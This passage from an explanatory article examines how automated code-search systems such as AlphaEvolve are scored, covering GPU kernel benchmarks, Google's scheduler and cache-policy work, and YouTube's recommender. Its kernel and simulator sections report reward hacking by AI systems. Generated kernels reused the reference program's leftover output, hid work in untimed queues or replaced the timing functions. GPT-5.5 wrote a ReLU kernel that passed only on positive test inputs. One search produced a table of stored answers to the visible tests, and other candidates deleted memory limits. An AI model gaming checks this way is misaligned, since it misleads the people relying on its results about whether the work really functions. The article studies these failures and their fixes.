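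At least part of the gain at Klarna, a payments company, was measured directly. Over three weeks, AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate versions of one of the company's largest machine-learning training pipelines, or about one every five minutes. Klarna reports that throughput, the amount of data processed per second, doubled while the quality of the resulting model improved. Measuring throughput normally means running the training code on real hardware. The test is then nearly the same as the eventual use, so the gain is less likely to disappear in practice. Model quality is usually computed on recorded data. Neither figure measures the effect on Klarna's customers, and faster training does not by itself improve lending decisions.

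In *AlphaEvolve Pod*, the advertising group WPP describes its scorer more fully than most customers do. The search evolved a neural network that predicts whether a campaign's performance will be good, average or poor. The scorer trained each candidate and tested it on held-out data, for up to 1,000 rounds per search. After that many rounds, the held-out data no longer provide an independent test, even if the networks never train on them. One candidate scored highly because its code failed to switch the network from training to testing mode, and WPP now recommends that people read the best programs before using them. The company reports gains in prediction accuracy of up to 10%, measured on datasets rather than in new campaigns.

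The chemical company BASF instead wanted a model of its supply network that would reproduce what happens there, including its planners' decisions. According to Google Cloud, the company supplied three years of stock, demand and production records. Recorded data suit this purpose because much of what BASF wants from the model is resemblance to the past. The reported improvement of over 80% is in the model's quality, and the effect on the supply chain depends on how planners use the model.

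### Where measured scores came in

Systems did not move steadily from closed checks to measured scores over these years. CodeEvolve, from 2025, uses the same kind of scorer as FunSearch two years earlier. In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the user can replace the scorer without changing the rest of the loop, so the choice of scorer depends mainly on the task.

Measured scores have become common where the goal is faster software. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers ran candidate kernels on the graphics chips of the Frontier supercomputer. The software company JetBrains reports speeding up its programming tools by 15 to 20%, and one of its directors stresses that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Timing a program takes minutes, rarely harms anyone, and measures something close to what the developers want. However, timings vary a little from run to run,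 so they do not fully meet Google's request for a deterministic scorer.

Mathematicians have kept using closed checks because these test the goal directly. Whether a set contains a line in every direction does not depend on laboratory conditions, so a physical measurement would only add noise. When mathematicians wanted more certainty than the scorer gave, they added a proof.

Systems for forecasting and scientific data analysis have also continued to use fixed data, but for a practical reason. A search can test thousands of programs on last year's admissions or sales in the time it would take to test one on next month's. Recorded data are a proxy for future data, on which a forecaster would ideally be scored. The proxy works as long as the future resembles the past, but a pandemic or a change in shopping habits can make the two differ.

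In a few areas, only the last step now takes place in the real world. The new program reached FM Logistic's workers only after the search was over. Google likewise searched for data-centre scheduling rules in a simulator before using the best one on its machines. In robotics, Ma and colleagues followed Eureka with *DrEureka* (2024), which trains controllers in simulation, where falls can't break the robot. It then tries them on real robots, including a four-legged one that balances on a yoga ball.

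None of the ten entries takes its selection score from live users. Outside these ten, developers at YouTube have tested model changes on live viewers.

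## GPU kernels timed on real hardware

A kernel is a program that performs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip (GPU) or another accelerator. Large AI models run the same kernels over and over, so even a small speedup saves a lot of computing time. But running times are easy to misread, and automated searches have repeatedly lowered the measured time without making the computation faster.

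### How a kernel gets its score

Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 problems released in 2025. Each problem is a short program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and the task is to write a kernel that gives the same output in less time. The set contains 100 single operations, 100 chains of operations and 50 complete networks.

The scorer compiles the candidate, runs it and the PyTorch program on the same random inputs, and compares the outputs. They only have to agree within a small tolerance, because a kernel that adds numbers in a different order also rounds them differently. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, set the tolerance at 0.001. The candidate first runs three times untimed, which fills the chip's caches (small, fast memories) and lets its clock speed settle. It then runs ten times with a timer. Its score is

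speedup = reference time / average candidate time,

so a score of 2 means twice as fast as PyTorch and 0.5 means half as fast.

Researchers often summarise the speedups on n problems with the geometric mean, the nth root of their product. Speedups of 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1, compared with an ordinary mean of 1.25. The geometric mean is also less sensitive to extreme values. If 249 kernels have a speedup of 1 and one has a false speedup of 374, the ordinary mean is 2.49 and the geometric mean 1.02.

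### What moves the number

Timings vary most for small inputs, where launching the kernel takes up much of the total time. Du, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kernel-Smith* that timing errors build up in an evolutionary search, because a mediocre kernel with a lucky timing can become a parent in place of a better one, and later generations build on it. They kept the variation within 1% by doing warm-up runs, repeating measurements and removing outliers.

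Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, spent much longer on each measurement. They gave every candidate 30 minutes on a GPU that ran nothing else, because other programs disturbed the timings even when the GPU looked nearly idle. At that rate, one GPU would take about three weeks to time 1,000 candidates. They ran the candidate and the reference in random order, because whichever runs second benefits from a warmed-up chip, and they checked any speedup above 3x on another GPU.

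Clock speed and the choice of reference also change the result. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three different speedups for the same set of kernels, which a search at Amazon generated for 235 problems.

| Where the kernels ran | Compared with | Speedup (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly NVIDIA's official test site, clock fixed at 1,500 MHz | NVIDIA's optimised PyTorch baseline | 4.47 |
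| Amazon's GPUs, clock free to reach about 1,965 MHz | The same baseline | 5.30 |
| Amazon's GPUs, clock free to reach about 1,965 MHz | PyTorch's automatic compiler | 11.2 |

The baseline's time is a fixed, published figure, so running the candidates at a higher clock speed raises their speedup without any change to the code. The speedup in the last row is higher still because the automatic compiler's code is about half as fast as NVIDIA's baseline.

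Caches can even turn a speedup into a slowdown. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimised layer of an image-recognition network that was clearly faster than the original when tested alone but made the whole network slower. In the isolated test, the layer loaded its inputs from the GPU's main memory. In the full network, the preceding layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache, and the new layer's way of reading memory no longer helped.

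The speedup also depends on the chip model. Li and colleagues optimised their kernels on NVIDIA's A100, where the median speedup was 1.42. On four other NVIDIA GPUs it was between 1.18 and 1.34. Thompson's evolved circuit depended much more on its hardware, and lost fitness when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

### AlphaEvolve's kernels for training and attention

A kernel that multiplies large matrices splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size. AlphaEvolve evolved a better rule for a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues scored each candidate rule by the kernel's running time on real TPUs, which are Google's accelerators.

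The matrix shapes came from the kernel's actual users, so the timings reflected real work. Half of the shapes determined the selection score, and the other half served as a final test. Candidates could change only the tile sizes, not the arithmetic, so a faster kernel could not give a wrong answer.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Running 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of the kernel's time, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. Google uses the rule in production. The search took days, while engineers had spent months on such work.

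AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. It started from compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, in a model that Google runs on GPUs. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup for the kernel and a 15% speedup for the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Here a candidate could compute wrong results, so the search compared its outputs with the original code's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

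### Speedups without faster computation

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which searches for faster kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. The company claimed that the system had made some operations up to 100 times as fast. On 20 February the X user miru_why showed that the 100-fold speedup came from a flaw in the evaluation script. According to Qu and colleagues, the script reused memory, so a kernel could pass by returning the correct answer that the reference program had left there.

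Sakana AI tightened the tests in a revised study later in 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the study varies the test inputs and uses a language model to check the code for faults. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the AI CUDA Engineer achieved a mean speedup of 1.36 on KernelBench's chains of operations and produced correct kernels for 82% of them. A mean over many problems would be well below the best single result even without the flaw, so this speedup does not show how much the flaw had inflated the original results.

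CUDA-L1 describes a different flaw, in which KernelBench's timer did not cover work sent to parallel queues on the GPU. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring kernels more often. In an early version, 82 of the 250 generated kernels moved work to these queues, and the reported overall speedup was 18-fold although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue.

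Other tricks appeared in the same project. Some kernels returned a placeholder and did the computation only when the correctness test read it, after the timer had stopped. Outside users discovered this trick. Other kernels made the problem smaller or reused stored results.

After these repairs, Li and colleagues report a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. A few very large speedups, up to 120, raise the mean. Speedups this large are suspicious, but some are real. One kernel achieved a genuine 64-fold speedup when multiplying a diagonal matrix by another matrix. The reference performed a full matrix multiplication, while the kernel got the same result by scaling each row of the other matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry.

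### KernelBench-Verified

By 2026, many papers had reported that language models could beat PyTorch on KernelBench. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested this claim with two changes to the scoring and published the results in July 2026. Seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI each made five independent attempts at every problem, and only each model's fastest correct kernel counted. The researchers did all the timing on NVIDIA's H200 GPU.

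Zhang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by changing a setting in the PyTorch reference. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices in a slow, high-precision mode. The setting lets it use the GPU's specialised matrix units, which are up to eight times as fast and lose little accuracy. Without this change, a generated kernel that used these units looked much faster than PyTorch, although anyone could have got the same gain from the setting.

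Zhang and colleagues also changed the correctness test, running every kernel on four kinds of input, because KernelBench's usual inputs had let a wrong kernel pass. Those inputs are drawn between 0 and 1. The operation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so it doesn't change such inputs. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the dimensions used in the test, for a reported speedup of 374 times.

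| Test inputs | Errors they are meant to catch |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | Basic mistakes |
| The same numbers times 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| The same numbers times 0.01 | Errors that appear close to zero |
| The same numbers times −1 | Shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

They also dropped three problems whose correct output is zero for every input. A kernel that just returned zeros would have been correct and shown a 30- to 200-fold speedup.

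GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels went from faster to slower on average. The other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, but its slow kernels were slow enough to bring the mean below 1.

Most of the fall came from replacing the weak baseline with a faster reference. On chains of operations, the faster reference cut GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On single operations, the additional inputs cut the score from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, where successive ratios add up, the faster reference accounts for about 95% of the fall for chains and 62% for single operations.

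Zhang and colleagues also counted the problems on which each change affected the result for at least one of the seven models. The faster reference alone cut a model's speedup by at least half on 21.2% of the 250 problems. The additional inputs alone exposed a faulty kernel on 11.6%, and both changes affected results on 2.4%.

The additional inputs caught ordinary mistakes as well as exploits. One kernel by GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This is correct algebra, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors. The kernel passed on the original inputs and failed on inputs three times as large.

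The new tests also missed some exploits. Two language models reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues judged four of these to be real exploits. There may be others that only one model flagged or that both missed.

GPT-5.5 reached 1.63 on chains of operations in a lower-precision number format, where PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, so the score of 0.88 does not mean that language models cannot write fast kernels. Matrix multiplication takes less time in that format, so merging the remaining steps into one kernel saves a larger share of the total.

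The study also tested single attempts rather than evolutionary search, so the models never saw the results of earlier kernels. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback to improve both correctness and speed, but warn that a model told which tests it failed could change its code to pass them without fixing the underlying error.

### What longer searches do to the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this risk in general software. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small text parser to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features and use them to improve their code. Private tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests separately covered grouping records and joining tables, and a private test might require both in one query.

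The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but the gap between visible and private scores persisted as the searches went on, and the worst gaps often grew. The gap also increased with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length, although individual runs varied widely.

One search for a C compiler first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the private ones. The search later produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, and this table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the private ones. The search selected the table because it had the higher selection score.

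Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which describes the effect on the score better than the cause. With added tests of combined features, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Kernels are much smaller than most of these programs, so their gaps may differ in size.

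### The hardware limit as a yardstick

A speedup depends on how slow the reference is. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from NVIDIA, instead compare a kernel with the shortest time that the hardware allows. They took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated a limit for each one:

T_limit = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

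A kernel cannot finish before the chip has done the arithmetic and moved the data, so the slower of the two sets the limit. With T_base as the time of an optimised baseline and T as the time of the candidate, the score is

S = (T_base − T_limit) / [(T − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit)].

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 50/75, or 0.67, and one that takes 60 scores 0.83.

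This score shows how much room for improvement is left. In tests by Lin and colleagues, some kernels with a speedup of 3 had closed less than 20% of the gap between the reference and the limit, while others had closed more than 80%. A time below the limit also means that either the timing or the calculated limit is probably wrong. But the calculation uses only the sizes of the inputs, so it misses legitimate shortcuts that depend on their values. Some limits may also be out of reach in practice.

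Lin and colleagues use a stricter timing procedure than KernelBench's. They fix the clock speed, clear the cache before each of 50 timed runs and repeat the whole procedure three times. They also give each run fresh copies of the inputs at new memory addresses, so that a kernel cannot return an answer stored from an earlier run.

Even so, they rejected 589 submissions from their own optimising agents, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. The most common offence, in 259 cases, was calculating with less precision than the problem required. Another 134 submissions replaced the functions that measure time. To stop kernels from hiding work in parallel queues, Lin and colleagues banned such queues, even for legitimate uses.

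### Searches that hold up under stricter timing

CompoundingKernel, the Amazon system, shows that a search can still make large gains on this benchmark. Its agents started from the PyTorch definitions and selected kernels using only timings from Amazon's own GPUs. Qu and colleagues then submitted the kernels to NVIDIA's site, which timed them as a final test. The kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the optimised baseline across 209 problems, with a median of 3.78, though two were slower than the baseline. On 11 November 2026, the kernels ranked first on all three public leaderboards the team had entered.

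The final test was not completely separate from the search. The agents never saw the official scores, but people used the public rankings to decide which kernels to submit and which problems should get more computing power.

The search also kept slower kernels as possible parents. On one problem, a redesign cut the speedup from 9.71 to 1.52, so a search that always built on the fastest kernel would have abandoned it. Later versions fixed the redesign's faults, and the speedup eventually reached 27.36, measured on Amazon's GPUs. About 93% of the kernels in that search descended from the redesigned kernel.

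For another task, the search produced a kernel that ran fast on Amazon's machines but took too long to compile on NVIDIA's site, which rejected three versions in a row. The selection score measured only running time, so it did not penalize slow compilation.

Zeng and colleagues tested kernels in conditions closer to actual use. Their search measures each kernel's speed individually, but accepts a kernel only if the complete language model gives correct results and runs faster with it. When a kernel fails this test, the search uses the result to guide further attempts. Across ten language models, running times fell by a factor of 3.91 on the A100 and 6.98 on the newer H100.

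These speedups are relative to PyTorch's basic mode, which runs each operation separately. They ranged from 1.24 times to nearly 33 times, and the largest were for models that PyTorch runs very inefficiently in this mode. The generated attention kernels were competitive with expert-written ones for some input sizes and slower for others. The workloads were complete models running a fixed script, without live users.

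The maintainers of SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for running language models, have accepted code produced by Kernel-Smith, an evolutionary system that Du and colleagues built on OpenEvolve. This is good evidence that the maintainers found the code useful, but it does not show how much time the code saves in operation. The evidence for AlphaEvolve's tiling rule is stronger, because Google uses the rule in production and reports that it reduced total training time.

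### Measured speed and checked correctness

A kernel's score combines its speed, measured on a physical machine, with a closed check of its correctness, which compares outputs on chosen inputs. More careful timing makes the speed measurement more reliable, but repeating the correctness check on the same inputs will usually give the same result, even if that result is wrong.

Testing a kernel on more inputs helps only if some of them would make a faulty kernel give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs, while earlier work had used five. But GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would pass even a million tests if the inputs contained only positive numbers, though a single input with negative numbers is enough to expose it.

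Qu and colleagues found a similar gap in the official tests of SOL-ExecBench. One of their early kernels passed every official case with a speedup of 5.73, but its rounding errors were too large on some other input sizes. Repairing it reduced the speedup to 4.17, but the search then built on the repaired version and reached 15.20.

Even an isolated test on realistic numbers can miss an error. Zeng and colleagues describe kernels that read beyond the end of their data. These kernels produced correct output in a small test, where the neighbouring memory happened to be readable, but could crash in a complete model.

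AlphaEvolve avoided these problems because its tiling candidates could not change the arithmetic and human experts checked its attention code. Neither safeguard works easily for CompoundingKernel, whose kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines and are written by agents faster than people can review them. Qu and colleagues looked for tools that could prove the kernels correct but found none that could handle the newest features of NVIDIA's chips, so they describe their kernels as tested rather than proved correct.

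## Google's data centres: searching in a simulator, measuring the fleet

A rule that decides which machine runs which job is harder to test than a kernel, which researchers can time on one chip in minutes. The rule's effect appears only across many machines and jobs, and a bad rule disrupts other people's work during the test. When Google used AlphaEvolve to improve such a rule, it scored the candidates in a simulator and measured only the winner on its real machines.

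### Stranded resources

Borg is the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs processor (CPU) cores and memory. If a machine runs out of either one, it can't accept more jobs, and Novikov and colleagues call the unused amount of the other "stranded".

Suppose machine A has 8 cores and 8 GB of memory free, and machine B has 4 cores and 16 GB. A job that needs 2 cores and 8 GB fits on either.

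| Where the job goes | Left on A | Left on B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 6 cores, 0 GB | 4 cores, 16 GB |
| Machine B | 8 cores, 8 GB | 2 cores, 8 GB |

Putting the job on A strands 6 cores. If a job that needs 8 cores and 8 GB arrives next, neither machine can take it, although together they have 10 cores and 16 GB free. If the earlier job had gone to B, the new one would fit exactly on A.

### The rule that AlphaEvolve found

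Borg ranks the machines that could run a job, partly by a priority score. The search evolved the function that calculates this score from four numbers: the CPU and memory that the job needs, and the CPU and memory that the machine has free. The winning function is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory.

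The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they differ, so they favour machines where the job would take equal shares of the free CPU and memory. In the example, the job would take a quarter of A's free cores and all of its free memory, for a score of −5.5. On B, it would take half of each, for a score of −3, so the rule chooses B.

The terms c and m favour machines with more free space. They add up to at most 2 on any machine that has room for the job, while the other two terms have no upper limit, so a severe imbalance outweighs everything else. Favouring emptier machines is the opposite of best fit, the packing rule that fills the fullest bin first. Best fit makes sense when the aim is to use few bins, but a data centre's machines are there whether or not they have jobs. Novikov and colleagues say the function is tailored to Google's workloads and capacity,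 so it may not suit another company.

### From the simulator to the fleet

A simulator of Google's data centres scored candidates for selection, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity across the fleet. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning function on more recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule on those workloads, and Google deployed it across the fleet.

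The rollout carried limited risk because the function only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad function could waste capacity but could not put a job on a machine without room for it. Engineers could also read and debug the code, which Novikov and colleagues give as a reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning. Deep reinforcement learning would have produced a neural network instead of a short formula.

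Measurements across the fleet after the rollout showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Novikov and colleagues say these measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't publish the simulated gain, so readers can't judge how close the two were.

They also don't explain how they estimated how much the old rule would have stranded. As with FM Logistic's routes, a change in the workload could look like a gain unless Google compared the old and new rules under similar conditions.

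Google tried only the winning rule on real machines. Measuring it across the fleet could have revealed that it did well only in the simulator, but not whether a losing candidate would have done better.

### When a simulator is good enough

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that automated search suits much of computer systems research because candidates are easy to test. Researchers can run a new scheduler or router under representative workloads and see whether it is faster. They can usually also check that it still does its job, for example that a router forwards every packet. A simulator can run these tests orders of magnitude faster than the real system. Cheng and colleagues tried 11 tasks with OpenEvolve, and each took a few hours and cost at most tens of dollars.

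One task was to save money with spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60 to 90% less than ordinary ones but that the provider can take back at any time. The candidates were policies for deciding when a job with a deadline should use a spot instance, use an ordinary machine or wait. In a simulator using recorded availability, the best policy saved 7% more on average than the best published one. The 7% figure comes from the full set of recordings, including the 30% used in the search, so the test was not entirely independent.

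A simulator can be inaccurate and still pick the right candidate. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, explain that an error of the same size for every candidate cancels out when the search compares them. For two candidates A and B,

simulated gap = true gap + (error for A − error for B).

Suppose candidate A really saves 3% and candidate B saves 2%. If the simulator overstates both savings by 1 percentage point, A still ranks first, with 4% to B's 3%. If it overstates only B's savings, by 2 points, B ranks first, with 4% to A's 3%. Picking the highest score therefore favours candidates whose savings the simulator happens to overstate.

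For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues argue that how faithful a simulator must be depends on both the system and what the search may change. Borg's candidates could only rank machines. If the simulator was wrong about how long a machine takes to start a job, the error would probably affect all candidates about equally. But jobs can also slow each other down when they share a machine, and a simulator that ignored this would score rules that put competing jobs together too highly.

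Hwang and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when a simulator's error matters. They altered one calculation at a time in a simulator of the software that runs language models for users, and treated the unaltered version as the truth. They built 29 pairs of problems. In each pair, the altered simulator recommended the same design for two workloads, but that design was right for only one of them, so always following the simulator would score 50%.

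Of thirteen models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored nearly perfectly with the unaltered simulator and almost as well when one of its calculations was altered. Most of the others scored closer to 50% with the altered simulator. GPT-6 Sol chose correctly in about 95% of the cases where the simulator was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. Models sometimes identified the faulty calculation and still chose the wrong design. The strongest models might be useful for reviewing a simulator's recommendations, although real systems can differ from a simulator in more ways than a single altered calculation.

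### Solutions that worked only in the evaluator

The Berkeley group's follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), documents several cases in which a solution scored highly but did not work.

| Task | What the candidate did | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread the parts of a language model, called experts, evenly over several chips | Gave 97% of the experts zero weight | The load looked well balanced |
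| Send data between clouds cheaply | Left out some of the data | Costs appeared to fall by 90% |
| Place models on chips with limited memory | Deleted the memory limit and suppressed the resulting error | The limit no longer applied |

These evaluators lacked a rule that a human designer would have taken for granted. Cheng and colleagues fixed the load-balancing evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. They found that such exploits were more common and subtler when the language model could rewrite a whole file, so they recommend starting with edits to marked sections. Google's scheduling search was similarly restricted, because a function that takes four numbers and returns a score has no access to the simulator's limits.

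Too little variety in the workloads causes a different problem. When Cheng and colleagues evolved spot-instance policies on a single pattern of availability, the policies did worse on other patterns. Adding more varied recordings reduced the drop in performance.

Simulators can also be noisy. In a network simulation, data transfers started at random moments within a 10-millisecond window, so the same program scored differently from run to run. One search system, GEPA, first compares each new program with its parent on a small sample. It rejected 89 to 97% of proposals on this task. Cheng and colleagues say the noise caused valid proposals to be lost, and they recommend using the median of several runs.

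### What a recording leaves out

A recording shows what happened under the old policy, so replaying it is a fair test of a new policy only if the new policy would not have changed the recorded events.

In the earlier example, the old rule might have put the small job on machine A, leaving no room for the job that needed 8 cores and 8 GB. Suppose the larger job's owner got tired of waiting and cut it to 4 cores and 4 GB, which fitted on B. The recording would then contain only the reduced version of that job. When a simulator replays the recording, both rules place every job, so the new rule appears to offer no benefit, even though it would have let the owner run the original job.

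A simulator can also exaggerate a new rule's gain if it reuses the recorded job times. Those times were measured on the machines where the old rule put the jobs, so they will be too short if the new rule packs jobs more tightly and the jobs slow each other down. The free space in a snapshot also depends on where the old rule put earlier jobs, so a simulator that starts from a snapshot needs to run long enough for the new rule's placements to replace the old ones.

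Recordings work better for events that the policy hardly affects. One customer's job barely changes how many spot instances a cloud provider has available, so replaying past availability is reasonable. If thousands of customers adopted the same policy, they would compete for the same machines, and past availability would no longer be a good guide.

Measuring the fleet avoids these errors for the chosen rule because real jobs and their owners respond to that rule. Owners may also change what they submit once more capacity is available, which a replay of old jobs cannot show.

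### Cache replacement

Google's researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on other parts of the company's infrastructure, with different kinds of scorer. None of the published accounts describes scoring candidates on production machines.

| What the search improved | Selection score | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | Simulated processor running recorded programs | 8.2% over a standard policy, simulated |
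| Code layout | Performance on real, isolated machines | 1.6% for a compiler and 0.23% for Google Search, on test workloads |
| Storage compaction in Spanner | Not stated | 20% less write amplification, with no statement of where Google measured it |

A cache's replacement policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had found better policies in two days, a task that previously took months. They did not name the scorer, but Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) appear to describe the same work in *ArchAgent*. They scored each candidate in ChampSim, a simulator that runs recorded sequences of a program's instructions. The score was the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, relative to a policy that discards whatever has gone unused the longest.

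ChampSim's use of recorded instructions hid a failure in one candidate, Policy12. The policy made writes skip the cache, which the simulator does not support, so those writes disappeared instead of reaching main memory. ChampSim has a check against this, but compiling the simulator for speed removes the check. Policy12 appeared to beat Mockingjay, the best existing policy on a standard set of programs, by 3 to 4%. On a real machine, a program that lost these writes would later read outdated data and could crash or give wrong results. In the simulator, the program carried on normally because its instructions came from a recording of a run in which every write had worked.

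The loophole probably did little harm while people wrote the policies, because a researcher acting in good faith would not submit a policy that loses data. An automated search tries many more designs, including some that the simulator's developers never anticipated.

The choice of recording also made a large difference. Mockingjay beat the standard policy by 7.0% on the usual test programs but was 9.5% slower on recordings of Google's workloads. On those recordings, the best evolved policy was 8.2% faster than the standard one, compared with 2.9% for the best existing policy.

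Simulating a processor is so slow that one full-length run could take more than 12 hours. Gupta and colleagues therefore used short runs in the search and longer ones for the final test, and some gains from the short runs did not carry over. For Google's workloads, the search used the first 20 million instructions and the final test used 75 million. Both used the same 11 workloads, so the final test checked whether the gain held in a longer run, but not whether it extended to other software.

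Cache policies are part of a chip's circuitry, so building a chip to test each candidate would be impractical. The simulator doesn't calculate how much chip area a policy needs or whether it would limit the clock speed, so people had to check by hand that the final designs were realistic.

### Code layout

A processor spends less time waiting for instructions from memory when code that runs together is stored close together. Google's Propeller tool rearranges the code within each function of a finished program. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find a rule that also interleaves pieces of different functions.

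The researchers scored candidates on real machines because simplified performance models can miss details of the hardware. Each trial ran a version of Clang, a widely used compiler, ten times. They fixed the clock speed at 75% of its maximum and turned off features that make timings vary, which reduced the variation between runs to 0.02–0.04%. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule 12 times, and a tuning program tried 100 settings for each version, making 1,200 trials in 2.7 days.

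Detecting such small gains requires very steady measurements. If single runs vary by 0.03%, the standard error of the difference between two versions, each run ten times, is 0.03 × √(2/10), or about 0.013%. A gain of 0.23% would be unmistakable. If runs varied by 1%, each version would need about 150 runs to reduce the standard error to half the gain.

The search used 100 of Clang's roughly 3,000 modules as its workload. On the full workload, the new layout was 1.6% faster than the best method that rearranges code only within functions. When the researchers put each function's pieces back together, the gain fell to about 0.3%, which is good evidence that most of the gain came from mixing pieces of different functions.

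The same rule made no difference to Google Search, a much larger program. Clang was not a good stand-in for Search, even with accurate timing on real hardware. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues retuned the rule on a test workload for Search and measured a gain of 0.23% over the layout method that Search already used. This gain comes from a test workload, and the paper does not report a rollout.

Novikov and colleagues also credit AlphaEvolve with insights for compiler strategies that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. Program size is easier to score than speed because it is the same every time it is measured. A search for smaller programs would not need isolated machines, although it would need to check that the programs still ran correctly and fast enough.

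### Storage compaction in Spanner

Spanner, Google's distributed database, stores data in a log-structured merge-tree. It writes new data to fresh files and periodically merges them, a process called compaction. Merging rewrites data already in storage, so Spanner writes more data than users submit. The ratio of data written to data submitted is called write amplification. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction and reduced write amplification by 20%.

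*Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space (Updated Version)* (2022) explains that databases accept the extra writing compaction causes because it makes reading more efficient and saves space. A search that scored only write amplification could improve its score by merging files less often, which would slow reads for users and leave Google with more data to store. Read speed and storage space would therefore be natural guardrail metrics.

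Novikov and colleagues report neither of these, and they don't say whether they scored the candidates on recorded requests, a test database or live Spanner. So the 20% could be a large saving in a working database or a result from replaying old requests.

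## YouTube's recommender: model changes tested on live viewers

YouTube's recommender chooses and ranks videos for each viewer. Recordings of past viewing are a weak test of a new version because they don't show how viewers would have reacted to videos they never saw. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses recordings to filter candidate versions, then tests the most promising ones on live viewers. The search adds the results to the prompts for later candidates.

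Each candidate is a change to the model that ranks suggestions on the watch page, where viewers pick their next video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the changes.

### Two nested problems

Training a ranking model is already an optimisation, so the search for a better model has two levels. At the inner level, training finds the weights that best fit a proxy:

θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L_proxy(D; θ, Φ).

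Here θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the log of past viewing. Φ is the configuration, which includes the network's architecture, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the reward. The reward is a formula that turns a viewer's behaviour into the value the model learns to predict. The loss, L_proxy, measures how far the predictions are from those values, and θ*(Φ) is the set of weights with the lowest loss under Φ.

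At the outer level, the search looks for the best configuration:

Φ* = arg max over Φ of E[M(θ*(Φ))], subject to G(Φ) ≤ C.

M stands for the live metrics YouTube wants to raise. E is their expected value, which is used because a single trial is noisy. G covers quantities such as the cost of training, and C is the limit on them.

M can't be used directly in training, because training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and no formula gives this for viewers' behaviour over the following days or weeks. Training uses the proxy instead, but a model can get better at the proxy while viewers get worse recommendations. If the reward counted every click equally, for example, better training could make the model better at finding clickbait.

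### One candidate from proposal to result

One successful candidate changed the part of the network that summarises the viewer's request as a list of numbers. Gemini proposed a gate, which multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. For example, a factor of 0.1 reduces an entry of 0.8 to 0.08. The gate can therefore reduce the influence of information that is irrelevant in that context.

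An architecture candidate like this one goes through six steps:

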